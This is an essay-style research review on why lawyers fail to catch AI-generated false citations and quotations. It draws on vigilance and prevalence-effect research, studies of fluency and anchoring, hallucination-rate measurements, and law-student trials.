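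The vigilance decrement is probably a weaker explanation for missed citation errors than its prominence in the literature suggests. Mackworth's observers could not pause the clock they were watching, while a lawyer can take a break and resume at the next citation, though a late-night filing deadline limits that freedom. Verification fatigue could still occur even if the vigilance decrement explains little, because a lawyer can become careless after fifty tedious checks for reasons that have little to do with sustained attention, such as resentment of the task.

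### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they miss fewer in total. This is called the prevalence effect.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described how people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants searched artificial images of baggage, and when the share of images with a target was cut from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a paper on cancer screening. Radiologists had already raised the possibility of such an effect, but Wolfe's group were the first researchers in visual cognition to explore it, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

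In other experiments, untrained people missed at least 40% of targets when targets appeared in 10% of trials or fewer, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports. Researchers have found the effect even in trained professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers. Drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that a participant who has answered "no target" hundreds of times presses the key out of habit before she can stop herself. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared, which seemed to be a serious challenge to the original finding. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then used more realistic baggage images in *Even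 in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, and found that people who could correct themselves still missed many rare targets. A lawyer can change her mind at any time before filing, so she has little to fear from habitual responses and should worry more about the errors that remained in the later experiment.

Another explanation is that people give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* proposes instead that, in changing displays, people search just as long but an item has to stand out more before they attend to it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mostly to mind wandering, which they measured in 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

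Each of these causes would feel different to a lawyer reviewing a draft. A lawyer who gives up early reads the first page of an opinion, sees that it is on the right subject and closes it. One who needs an error to stand out reads "exclusions" in the draft and "carve-outs" in the opinion and does not notice the difference. One whose mind has wandered looks over both passages while thinking about tomorrow's hearing. A court imposing sanctions would be unlikely to distinguish between these causes, and the lawyer herself might not know which had happened.

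Rarity also seems to make targets easier to miss, apart from any effect of tiredness. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two targets at once, one of which appeared less often. They missed the rarer target more often and took longer to respond when they did find it. The same people were looking for both targets in the same session, so boredom or fatigue should have affected both. A lawyer checking a draft is also looking for several kinds of error. If she keeps finding wrong page numbers and only one quotation has an altered word, she may get good at catching the page numbers and miss the quotation.

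### How rare are false citations?

Citation errors were common in the best-documented court cases. Steven Feldman admitted to 14 hallucinated cases out of 60 in *Flycatcher*, and about nine of the 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief were wrong in some way. Properly checking five citations chosen at random would have had about an 89% chance of finding at least one error in *Lacey* and about a 75% chance of finding at least one hallucinated case in *Flycatcher*. The prevalence effect is therefore a poor explanation for failures like these. It matters more for firms that do check their drafts and use systems that seldom invent a case.

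Liu and colleagues provide the most useful measurements of how often such systems hallucinate case citations. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models, each the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found hallucinations. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name and reference did not match.

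The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). Liu and colleagues conclude that hallucination rates no longer fall consistently from one generation to the next.

These figures leave out wrong pincites, altered quotations and misstated holdings, so the share of citations with any error must be higher. But a lawyer may see a lower rate of fake cases than in the study if she pays for a better model or supplies the cases herself. No comparable public figure appears to exist for a model released in 2026. The two percentages are best treated as reference points, since a current system's rate could be higher or lower than both.

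Both rates are below 10%, the level at which people in search experiments have missed 40% or more of the targets, while the early models' 25% rate is above it. A lawyer who checked a dozen citations from GPT-3.5 would very probably have found a fake one and been more suspicious when checking the next. With the mid-2024 model, she could expect to check about 80 citations before finding one.

Lawyers made citation errors before they had AI. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, describes more than ten typos that their AI checker found in appellate briefs from before AI was in common use. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as 216 F.3d 659 when the case is at 276 F.3d 659. The case is real, so a reader could still have found it by name. Long experience with such errors may have taught lawyers to treat a citation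 that doesn't match as a nuisance to fix, as the lawyers in *Lacey* first did.

Older figures for specialist legal tools look much worse, but they measure something different. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) put over 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve documents from a legal database before they write an answer. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, meaning that the answer contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. These percentages are for an earlier generation of products and don't describe current ones.

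One of its examples is still useful. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs*. Liu and colleagues would not have counted a citation to *Casey* as an error, since the case exists and the name is right. Such errors may well be more common than invented cases when a tool draws on a real database.

### A draft with 40 citations

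A small chance of error in each citation adds up over a whole brief. Suppose an AI system writes a brief with 40 citations, each with the same chance *p* of being false, independently of the others. The chance that the brief contains at least one false citation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^40. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of the false ones, the chance that she misses at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))^40.

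The table uses the two rates from Liu and colleagues for *p*. The catch rates of 80% and 50% are assumptions for illustration and don't come from any experiment.

| Share of citations that are false | Briefs with at least one false citation | At least one gets past a reviewer who catches 80% (assumed) | At least one gets past a reviewer who catches 50% (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 93% | 41% | 74% |
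| 1.23% (mid-2024 GPT-4o) | 39% | 9% | 22% |

At the higher rate, a reviewer who catches four out of five false citations still leaves a false one in 41% of briefs. To get that down to 1% of briefs, she would have to catch about 99.6% of them, or 98% at the lower rate.

The lower row also shows what might happen if reviewers become less watchful because errors are rare. If a firm moves from the worse system to the better one and its reviewers still catch 80% of false citations, the share of briefs left with at least one falls from 41% to 9%. If their catch rate drops to 50%, the share falls only to 22%. Even without review, 39% of the better system's briefs would contain a false citation, slightly less than the 41% for the worse system with reviewers who catch 80%. In this example, the prevalence effect can cancel only part of the better system's benefit.

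More citations would also offset some of it, and newer models tend to produce more per document. With 80 citations instead of 40, the 9% becomes 18%.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. A model that invents one case on an obscure point of law is likely to invent another, and fourteen fakes in one brief suggest that errors cluster. Suppose the average is still 6.57%, but all the false citations fall in a quarter of the briefs, where they make up about 26% of citations. A reviewer who catches 80% of false citations would then miss at least one in about 22% of all briefs, instead of 41%. Clustering also helps a careful reviewer in a way the formula omits, because finding one fake case gives her good reason to suspect the rest of that brief.

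The same rates are also relevant to Moray and Inagaki's objection, because they show how little a reviewer finds for the time she spends. If she needs five minutes to open a source and confirm that it is the right case, she finds a false citation about every hour and a quarter at the 6.57% rate, and one in nearly seven hours at 1.23%. In many jobs, it would be sensible to put less effort into a task with so little return. Lawyers do not have the same freedom, because *Park v. Kim* requires them to read every case they cite, and the hours saved on other citations do not help a client who loses a motion over one fake case.

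### What carries over to legal review

These experiments may not apply to lawyers, most obviously because lawyers have more time. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone, so a student who was looking elsewhere could not catch the event later. A false citation stays in the draft until someone removes it, so a distracted lawyer who misses it can still find it later if something prompts her to look again.

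She can also open the source, but being able to check was not enough to protect the students. They had the gauges and the map in front of them and knew that these were always right, yet they still followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions. Lawyers may do even worse, because a student needed only a glance to check, while a lawyer has to log in to a database, find the passage and read it.

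The students, however, were busy steering and had little at stake, since they were taking part for course credit. A lawyer risks her reputation and perhaps her license on a filing, and that very likely makes a difference. Yet Liu and colleagues note that some lawyers facing sanctions have told courts they did not have time to check their AI citations carefully. The explanation is self-serving, but it suggests that real work can create some of the same pressure as the simulation.

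Controlling the pace does little to prevent the prevalence effect. In a typical search experiment, participants decide when to stop looking and answer, and stopping too soon is one of the leading explanations for what they miss. A lawyer checking a citation also decides when to stop reading the opinion. The prevalence effect therefore seems more likely than the vigilance decrement to explain why she misses a false citation in a good draft, although the evidence comes from searches of images, not legal texts. Researchers could test this directly by giving lawyers the same brief with either two or twenty false citations among its forty citations and comparing the share of false ones they caught.

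How well the laboratory findings apply also depends on what the lawyer is checking. To find out whether a case exists, she types the reference into a database, and a blank result is hard to overlook even if nonexistent cases are rare. Their rarity may, however, lead her to skip the search. Comparing a quotation with the opinion is much closer to the laboratory tasks. She has to notice a small difference between two similar texts, most of the pairs will match, and she can miss an error even after doing everything a checklist requires.

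Deciding whether a holding supports the proposition is different because it requires interpretation. A lawyer can read every word of an opinion with full attention and still get this wrong, and two competent lawyers may disagree about a holding after an hour's discussion. The experiments with gauges, double jumps and hidden objects in luggage used tasks with a plain right answer, which participants would accept as soon as someone pointed to it. They therefore offer very little guidance on how reading an AI draft first affects a lawyer's interpretation of a holding.

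## Does polished prose lower a lawyer's scrutiny?

A lawyer usually reads an AI draft, which already looks finished, before she opens any of its sources. Lawyers and judges often blame this polish when a reviewer misses a false authority. Polish could mislead a lawyer in several ways. The prose may be so easy to read that she takes it for true. The citations may look so correct that she assumes someone did the research. Or, because the draft is complete, she may adopt its line of argument before thinking of her own. Psychologists have tested versions of each idea, mostly on students and members of the public, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

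### Prose that is easy to read

Processing fluency is how easily a person reads and understands a text. In theory, a reader notices this ease without knowing its source. Familiar, true statements also tend to be easy to take in, so she treats the ease as a sign of truth and stops questioning sooner.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, and the others at about chance level. In *Birds of a Feather Conjoin Flawlessly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested something closer to prose style by asking students how accurately various aphorisms described human behavior. Rhyming aphorisms, such as "what sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals," averaged 6.17 on a nine-point scale, while versions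 with the same meaning but no rhyme ("alcohol unmasks") averaged 5.26. The gap shrank when the researchers told students to separate an aphorism's meaning from its poetic qualities.

None of the participants were lawyers, and none could look anything up. The experiments show that ease affects people's guesses, but a lawyer who wonders whether a sentence appears in an opinion can check. For legal review, it matters more whether ease makes people put in less effort.

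*Overcoming Intuition* (2007), by Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that polished prose lowers scrutiny. The researchers gave 40 Princeton students three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Students who read the puzzles in small, faint italics solved 2.45 on average, while those who read them in a clear font solved 1.90. If hard-to-read text makes people think harder, easy text might well make them careless, and a law firm could improve its reviews by printing AI drafts in a font that is harder to read.

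Later studies did not support this result. Thompson and colleagues ran a series of similar experiments in 2013 and found that people spent longer on hard-to-read problems but generally did no better. Participants with high cognitive ability did improve on the original puzzles, an exception that might have mattered for lawyers. But when Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled the Princeton data with 16 replication attempts in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, they found no effect on solution rates, even among the most able participants.

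Song and Schwarz (2008) used a task more like proofreading. They asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Noah built the Ark, but 88% of those who read the question in a clear font missed the mistake, compared with 53% of those who read it in a hard-to-read one. This finding would be very relevant if it were secure, but the sample was small, and after what happened to the puzzle experiment, it needs a large replication before anyone relies on it.

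These failures remove the most famous reason for thinking fluent prose makes readers lazy. They do not show that fluent prose is harmless, because they concern fonts, whereas an AI draft's fluency comes from its wording.

### Citations in the right form

Before AI, a lawyer who cited *Fox v. Vice* as 563 U.S. 826 (2011) had almost certainly looked the case up or copied the reference from someone who had, so a correct volume, page, court and year were decent evidence of research. A language model can produce all of these without looking up the case. A reader who trusts a citation because of its form is making an inference that used to be sound, and she can make it even when the prose is dense and unpleasant.

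The most direct experiment is *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), by Ding and colleagues. Participants asked a chatbot questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. They reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who opened the citations reported less trust, but this result is harder to interpret because participants chose whether to check. Reading a random source may have lowered their trust, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to look. The participants were not selected for legal training.

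Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, asked 33 lawyers and 42 law students, recruited mainly through a Czech university, to rate two one-page acknowledgements of debt. Both documents met the legal requirements, but one was about 200 words long, while the other was about 250 words and set out the details more formally. On a five-point scale for correctness, the longer one averaged 4.67 and the shorter one 4.24. Of the 75 participants, 34 rated the longer document as more correct and nine rated the shorter one as more correct. Harasta and colleagues suggest that lawyers associate length with precision. But the longer version also contained more information, such as the article of the lease that set the rent, so it may have deserved part of its higher rating.

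F. Kay Behm, a federal judge in Michigan, described the same inference in *Jarrus v. Governor*, a 2025 decision excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025). The case involved a man and his mother whose AI-assisted brief cited real cases but misdescribed them. Behm wrote that the existence of the cases did not help them, because a lawyer or judge who recognizes a case may assume that the brief has represented it accurately. Her account is plausible, since she reads briefs for a living, but she was justifying a fine and had no data on how often this happens.

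Defects in form can also reveal a suspect draft. Litigators Jodi Swick and Jarrett Ganer describe several suspect filings in Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026). One opponent's papers suddenly became more polished and began to arrive on time. When Swick and Ganer looked closely, they found that the papers cited authorities by name only, without proper citations or pincites, and that all the authorities came from Swick and Ganer's own earlier briefs. In another case, a well-drafted complaint quoted contract provisions that were not in the contract. An opponent who knew the record could still notice these problems despite the polish, but Swick and Ganer could only write about the filings they noticed.

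### Starting from a finished draft

Anchoring is the pull of an initial number or idea on a later judgment. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration, reported in 1974, people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65, though the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the answer.

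Judges are susceptible too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 federal magistrate judges to set damages for a seriously injured plaintiff in a hypothetical case. Some of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case because it was supposedly worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of federal lawsuit. The motion had no merit, and almost all of them rejected it. They still awarded an average of $882,000, about 29% less than the $1,249,000 awarded by judges who never saw the motion. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015), the same researchers found that judges gave shorter sentences when they sentenced in months instead of years.

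Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, discusses this research in *Invisible Judgments*. She reports some evidence that judges can compensate for a bias if they know about it and want to correct it, but says that general awareness of bias isn't enough.

So legal training does not protect people from anchors. But those anchors were numbers, and the judges could not look up the right amount of damages. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, claims much more when he calls an AI first draft "the most seductive anchor imaginable." The only research he cites is Tversky and Kahneman's. Martin, who runs the legal AI company LawDroid, may be right about drafts, but an experiment with a spinning wheel is weak evidence about how a lawyer edits a ten-page brief.

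Research on designers and writers is a better comparison. Jansson and Smith found in *Design Fixation* (1991) that engineers who saw an example before starting work tended to copy its features, including its flaws. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an AI assistant that suggested text favoring one side. The suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. These writers received short suggestions as they typed, while a lawyer with a complete draft has even less left to decide.

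Dominguez Braswell describes how this could work in her own chambers. A law clerk who writes a bench memo, which summarizes a dispute for the judge, frames the issues, builds the chronology and selects the authorities. A judge who accepts the memo also accepts many of those choices without examining each one. A partner who edits an associate's brief does much the same, with or without AI.

If anchoring affects legal review, it probably causes omission errors more than commission errors. Suppose a draft argues that a contract is ambiguous when the better argument is that the other side waived its rights. An anchored lawyer could check every source, quotation and pincite and still file a brief that never mentions waiver. Anchoring seems less likely to make her miss a nonexistent case, because a database search for it would return nothing.

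### How readers rate AI legal text

Only a few researchers have studied how people react to legal text that an AI wrote, or that they believe an AI wrote. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments with 288 members of the British public. In two of them, participants read 18 short questions about traffic, planning and property law, each with an answer from either GPT-4o or a lawyer. They rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9.

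| Participants | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people not told the source | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 78 more people not told the source | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| 50 people told the source | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People who didn't know the source preferred the AI advice by a modest but statistically significant amount in both experiments. Among those who did know, the difference was not significant. They rated the AI advice slightly higher than the other two groups did, but the increase was larger for the lawyers' advice, which averaged 7.30, against 6.74 and 6.82 in the other groups. In the third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of text apart and did only a little better than chance.

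Ease of reading is a weak explanation for the preference. The AI answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but they were harder to read by Lix, a formula based on sentence length and long words, scoring 72 against 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, which would fit trust in legal form better than processing fluency. But Lix cannot measure how easy a text feels, and a well-organized paragraph of long words may still feel easy to read.

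In one of the traffic questions that readers judged, a man's son asked about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law." The AI answer repeated that name as though it were the law's real title. The lawyer presumed that the ticket was issued under section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained what that section prohibits. Both answers contained a section number, and most members of the public would not have known which to believe. The researchers did not assess whether the advice was accurate, so the ratings do not show that people preferred worse advice.

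Harasta and colleagues found that lawyers and law students were more skeptical of documents labeled as AI-generated. Each participant rated two debt documents, both written by people, with one labeled as AI-generated and the other as human-crafted. Correctness ratings averaged 4.69 under the human label and 4.21 under the AI label, and language ratings averaged 4.55 and 3.97. Lawyers seemed less affected by the label than students, but the difference was not statistically significant.

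Lawyers who know a draft came from AI won't necessarily check it properly. The participants rated and commented on documents with no planted legal errors, so their responses don't show whether they would have caught one. Much of their extra criticism of the AI-labeled documents concerned wording, structure and level of detail. If suspicion mostly makes a lawyer rewrite sentences, it won't help her find a misstated holding. She also has to know that AI was involved, and in *Lacey* the associate who built a brief on a colleague's AI-assisted outline didn't know that.

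The clearest report of AI drafts misleading legal experts comes from Poland. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three AI models on the exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. One part required a written judgment, which the official exam jury graded. The paper reports that the judgments looked legally valid at first, even to the jury. After reading them closely, the jury gave the best performer, GPT-4.1, 18 points out of 20 for the construction of its judgment and seven out of ten for language, but zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions. Its total was 37 out of 100, below the pass mark of 50.

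One of the judges said of GPT-4.1's work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully." This supports both sides, because experts formed a false first impression but corrected it when a grading sheet made them assess the legal provisions separately. The researchers reported that impression afterwards, but nobody measured it. In its detailed comments, the jury also found the prose grammatical but imprecise and hard to follow, so the format of a judgment probably impressed them at first more than the prose did.

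### A true paraphrase in quotation marks

Even an attentive reader can miss an error in an AI draft. In February 2026, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) of the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer, Heather Hersh, $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Hersh had used AI to draft much or all of a reply brief and had not checked it. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations, several of them attributed to *Fox v. Vice*, a real Supreme Court case. Elrod wrote that hallucinations now often take the form of false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognize than fake cases.

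One of the quotations is very close to a real sentence that also appears in the US Supreme Court's syllabus, the summary printed with an opinion. The table shows the quotation beside the real sentence.

| Quotation in Hersh's brief | The Court's wording |
|---|---|
| "Defendants may receive" | "permits the defendant to receive" |
| "only the portion of their fees" | "only the portion of his fees" |
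| "that they would not have incurred" | "that he would not have paid" |
| "but for the frivolous claim" | "but for the frivolous claim" |

The meaning is the same. A careful lawyer who read the brief without opening *Fox* would recognize the case, and the volume, first page and year are correct. The sentence also sounds like the Supreme Court. If she knew the law of attorney's fees, she would do some real legal thinking by comparing the sentence with the rule she remembered, and she would correctly conclude that it states the law.

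Having recently read the opinion would not help a lawyer much, because people remember meaning far better than wording. In a 1967 experiment, Jacqueline Sachs played recorded passages to people and then asked whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. When they had heard about 80 more syllables of the passage since the original sentence, they could still detect a change in meaning but were little better than chance at detecting a change in wording alone.

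Ehrlich, whose own near miss was also an accurate paraphrase in quotation marks, argues that expertise makes this worse because an expert knows what the sentence ought to say and fills it in. Experimental evidence suggests that he is only partly right. Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions with false premises, such as in which US state the forty-niners searched for oil. The students noticed more of the errors in their own field but still missed some. A fee specialist should therefore be better than a beginner at noticing that a draft has the *Fox* rule backwards. But her expertise won't help her know whether the Court wrote "incurred" or "paid," since she never had a reason to memorize the exact wording.

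Opening the source may not be enough either. If she reads the opinion only to confirm the holding, she will confirm it and miss the error. If she searches for the last five words of the quotation, she will find them and might well stop there. She will catch the error only if she searches for the whole sentence or compares it with the opinion word by word. The brief contained one clue, a quotation elsewhere from the same page of *Fox* about fees "that would not have been incurred but for the frivolous claim." A very alert reader might have wondered why the Court had made the same point twice in slightly different words.

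Courts treat a misquotation of this kind as harmful, though lawyers may feel otherwise because deleting the quotation marks would fix it. In a decision excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a lawyer explained that he had turned quotations into paraphrases and forgotten to remove the marks. The court answered that these were not drafting errors but repeated representations that the cases contained specific language. Another court charges $500 for a false citation and $1,000 for a false quotation or statement of law, under a formula reported by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

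### How much of this is shown

For now, the claim that fluent prose lowers scrutiny in legal review is an assumption. Schneiders and colleagues measured confidence, Harasta and colleagues measured ratings, and Karp and colleagues reported an impression. A lawyer can admire a draft and still check every citation, so these findings don't show how closely lawyers check. None of these researchers gave lawyers polished and unpolished versions of the same draft and counted the errors the lawyers caught. Experiments on trivia and aphorisms make the assumption reasonable, but they involved no checking.

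The case for legal form is somewhat stronger, because correctly formatted citations used to indicate research, and readers in Ding and colleagues' experiment trusted even random citations. That case could weaken as more lawyers learn that a correctly formatted citation may refer to a source that doesn't exist. Anchoring has the best evidence from legal professionals, but only for numbers such as damages and sentence lengths. It probably helps explain why lawyers overlook missing arguments more than why they overlook false authorities.

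The *Fox* quotation also suggests that polish gets too much blame. The invented sentence would have been just as hard to detect in an otherwise clumsy brief, because nothing on the page distinguishes it from a real one. Polish can do harm if it leads a lawyer not to open the opinion or to compare the words less closely, but a deadline or a long run of citations that turned out to be correct could have the same effect.

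## What have studies of lawyers and law students found?

In several trials, law students did realistic legal work with and without AI, and in most of them the AI helped. Students finished sooner, and with newer tools they also wrote better memos and letters. The results are weaker evidence of how well students checked the AI's work, because a student can hand in an accurate memo either by catching the tool's mistakes or by using a tool that made none.

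### Reading a complaint with AI help

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI tool that predates ChatGPT. In early 2022, 206 students from nine US law schools read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. Some students had no AI help. Others saw a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, or both. The highlighting shaded each word according to how much it had influenced the summary. Thomson Reuters supplied the tool and employed two of the four researchers. ETH Zurich, a university, paid for the study.

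Students with highlighting alone took an average of 941 seconds, about 30% less than the 1,338 seconds taken by those without AI. Accuracy was similar in all four groups, which answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly. The summary alone made no difference, and students with both were slower than those with only highlighting.

This is good evidence that AI can speed up reading without making it worse, at least when its output is sound. It doesn't show whether students would have noticed a bad summary, because Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both judged ready to publish. Of the 100 summaries they started with, 58 met that standard. A study of how well students check summaries would have needed to include the nine that satisfied neither attorney.

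The students also had an advantage over a lawyer reviewing a draft, because the answer to each factual question was somewhere in the complaint and they could tell when they had found it. A reviewer who has found three bad citations doesn't know whether there is a fourth.

Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study with the same tool, in which Norkute and colleagues (2021) timed two legally trained employees while they checked AI summaries for correctness and writing quality. The highlighting cut their average time per complaint from 148 seconds to 83. But the study had only two participants. It also had no numerical measure of quality, so the employees might have checked more efficiently or just less thoroughly.

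### False material in finished work

Law students used general-purpose chatbots in later trials. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 Minnesota students four drafting assignments and found that AI made them faster but improved the quality of their work little or not at all.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) found larger benefits with two newer tools. Vincent AI, then a vLex product, retrieves legal sources before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, worked through problems in steps before it answered. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students at Michigan and Minnesota each completed six tasks: two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives the number of students as 137 in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*

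The tasks resembled the work of a first- or second-year associate. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists a client email, a memo to a partner, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate, a letter about a covenant not to compete, and an analysis of a complaint. The students were trained on the tools beforehand, and graders marked their work blind.

The vLex and OpenAI tools both significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. Two law firms and the two law schools funded the trial, while vLex and OpenAI provided free access but no money.

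The hallucinations in the students' work are more relevant to checking. Schwarcz and colleagues concluded that Vincent did not increase hallucinations. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), a short summary of the trial, reports that the rate with Vincent was roughly the same as without AI, and that o1-preview added new hallucinations. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from Vincent's owner, claims that students using Vincent produced fewer hallucinations than students working alone. Schwarcz and colleagues' conclusion is more cautious, and they have less stake in the result.

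The extra hallucinations with o1-preview are commission errors by students who had trained on the tool and expected a grade. The trial used 2024 versions of both tools, so its rates don't apply to current products. But it shows that a basic check can fail even without a court deadline.

Researchers can't tell how well students checked AI drafts just by counting the errors in the finished work. Suppose one tool's drafts contain ten false citations and students remove five, while another tool's drafts contain 50 and students remove 45. Both sets of finished work contain five false citations, but the first group caught half of them and the second caught 90%. To measure this difference, researchers would have to compare each tool's raw output with what the students handed in.

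If vLex is right that students working without AI also produced some hallucinations, a count of hallucinations in AI-assisted work means little without a count for unassisted work. A firm that finds two false citations in its AI drafts may blame the tool without having checked its associates' own drafts as carefully.

### Starting with AI and revising with AI

Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen, then tested whether students who rely on AI understand the law less well. They posted the results in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About 100 second- and third-year students took part, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a Midwest Frontier AI review by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper, describes the study's four stages.

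| Stage | Task | Time limit | Who used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Work out a legal rule from five supplied sources | 75 minutes | Half of the students |
| Comprehension | Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Application | Write a memo applying the rule to a client's facts | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revision | Improve that memo | 20 minutes | Everybody |

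According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, students who used AI for a synthesis task did 50% to 70% better on it, and finished sooner, than students who didn't. When they later worked without AI, they did no worse on the comprehension questions and wrote better application memos, although the researchers had predicted that they would fall behind.

In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview, Schwarcz said that the advantage in the application memos disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of each student's synthesis memo. He concluded that AI had helped students understand the rule. A simpler explanation may be that students who had used AI had better notes, since they could consult their synthesis memos while writing the application memo. Either way, early AI use did not do the harm that the researchers expected.

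The students who had started with AI did better on the application task, which asked for weaknesses in the client's position and answers to counterarguments. That result also counts against the worry that a lawyer who starts from AI output will think too narrowly. But the students could use only the five sources in the packet, so the trial could not test whether AI use makes a lawyer overlook a controlling case outside the materials she was given.

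The researchers told the AI group to upload the sources, ask Gemini for the rule, then read the sources themselves, check the answer against them and ask follow-up questions. Students who followed these instructions were doing something close to a proper review, with five documents already on their screens. A lawyer with a 40-citation brief has to find and open far more, often with less time for each. The gains are therefore stronger evidence for firms whose lawyers read the sources than for firms whose lawyers skip them.

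In the revision stage, students with weaker memos tended to improve them, while many with stronger memos made theirs slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that the stronger students were tired after nearly three hours, had little time left, and deferred too much to Gemini, whose changes made their wording less precise. In his experience, writers easily overlook such changes because they already know what they meant. He calls this explanation speculation, but if it is right, the decline would be unusually direct evidence of automation bias in legal drafting, because these students accepted changes that made their own good text worse.

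Everybody used AI at this stage, so the results can't separate the effect of the AI from that of revising while tired and in a hurry. Chance could also produce a similar pattern. A memo that scores unusually well has often been lucky with its grader and is likely to score a little lower the second time, even if unchanged, while an unlucky memo is likely to score higher. A third group that revised by hand for the same 20 minutes would have helped with both problems.

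The finding fits Ehrlich's complaint that models alter facts over successive drafts, although the trial measured the quality of memos, not their citations. The risk for a law firm is that a lawyer checks a brief carefully, asks an AI system to tighten the prose, and then files the new version without checking it again.

### What students and lawyers say about their own checking

None of these trials shows how often people check AI output in ordinary work. Researchers have mostly studied that by asking them.

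John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed a convenience sample of 380 Indian law students online. Of these students, 52.6% said they cross-checked AI output only "sometimes," and 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Most reported encountering false citations, with 42.1% reporting several encounters and another 36.8% reporting occasional ones.

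Students who had come across false citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. John and colleagues suggest that a bad experience leads students to check more. This is plausible, but students who check more are also more likely to discover false citations. A student who never looks up citations will rarely learn that one was false, and may honestly report that she has never seen one. The survey asked about both things at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Students also reported their own checking, and may have overstated it.

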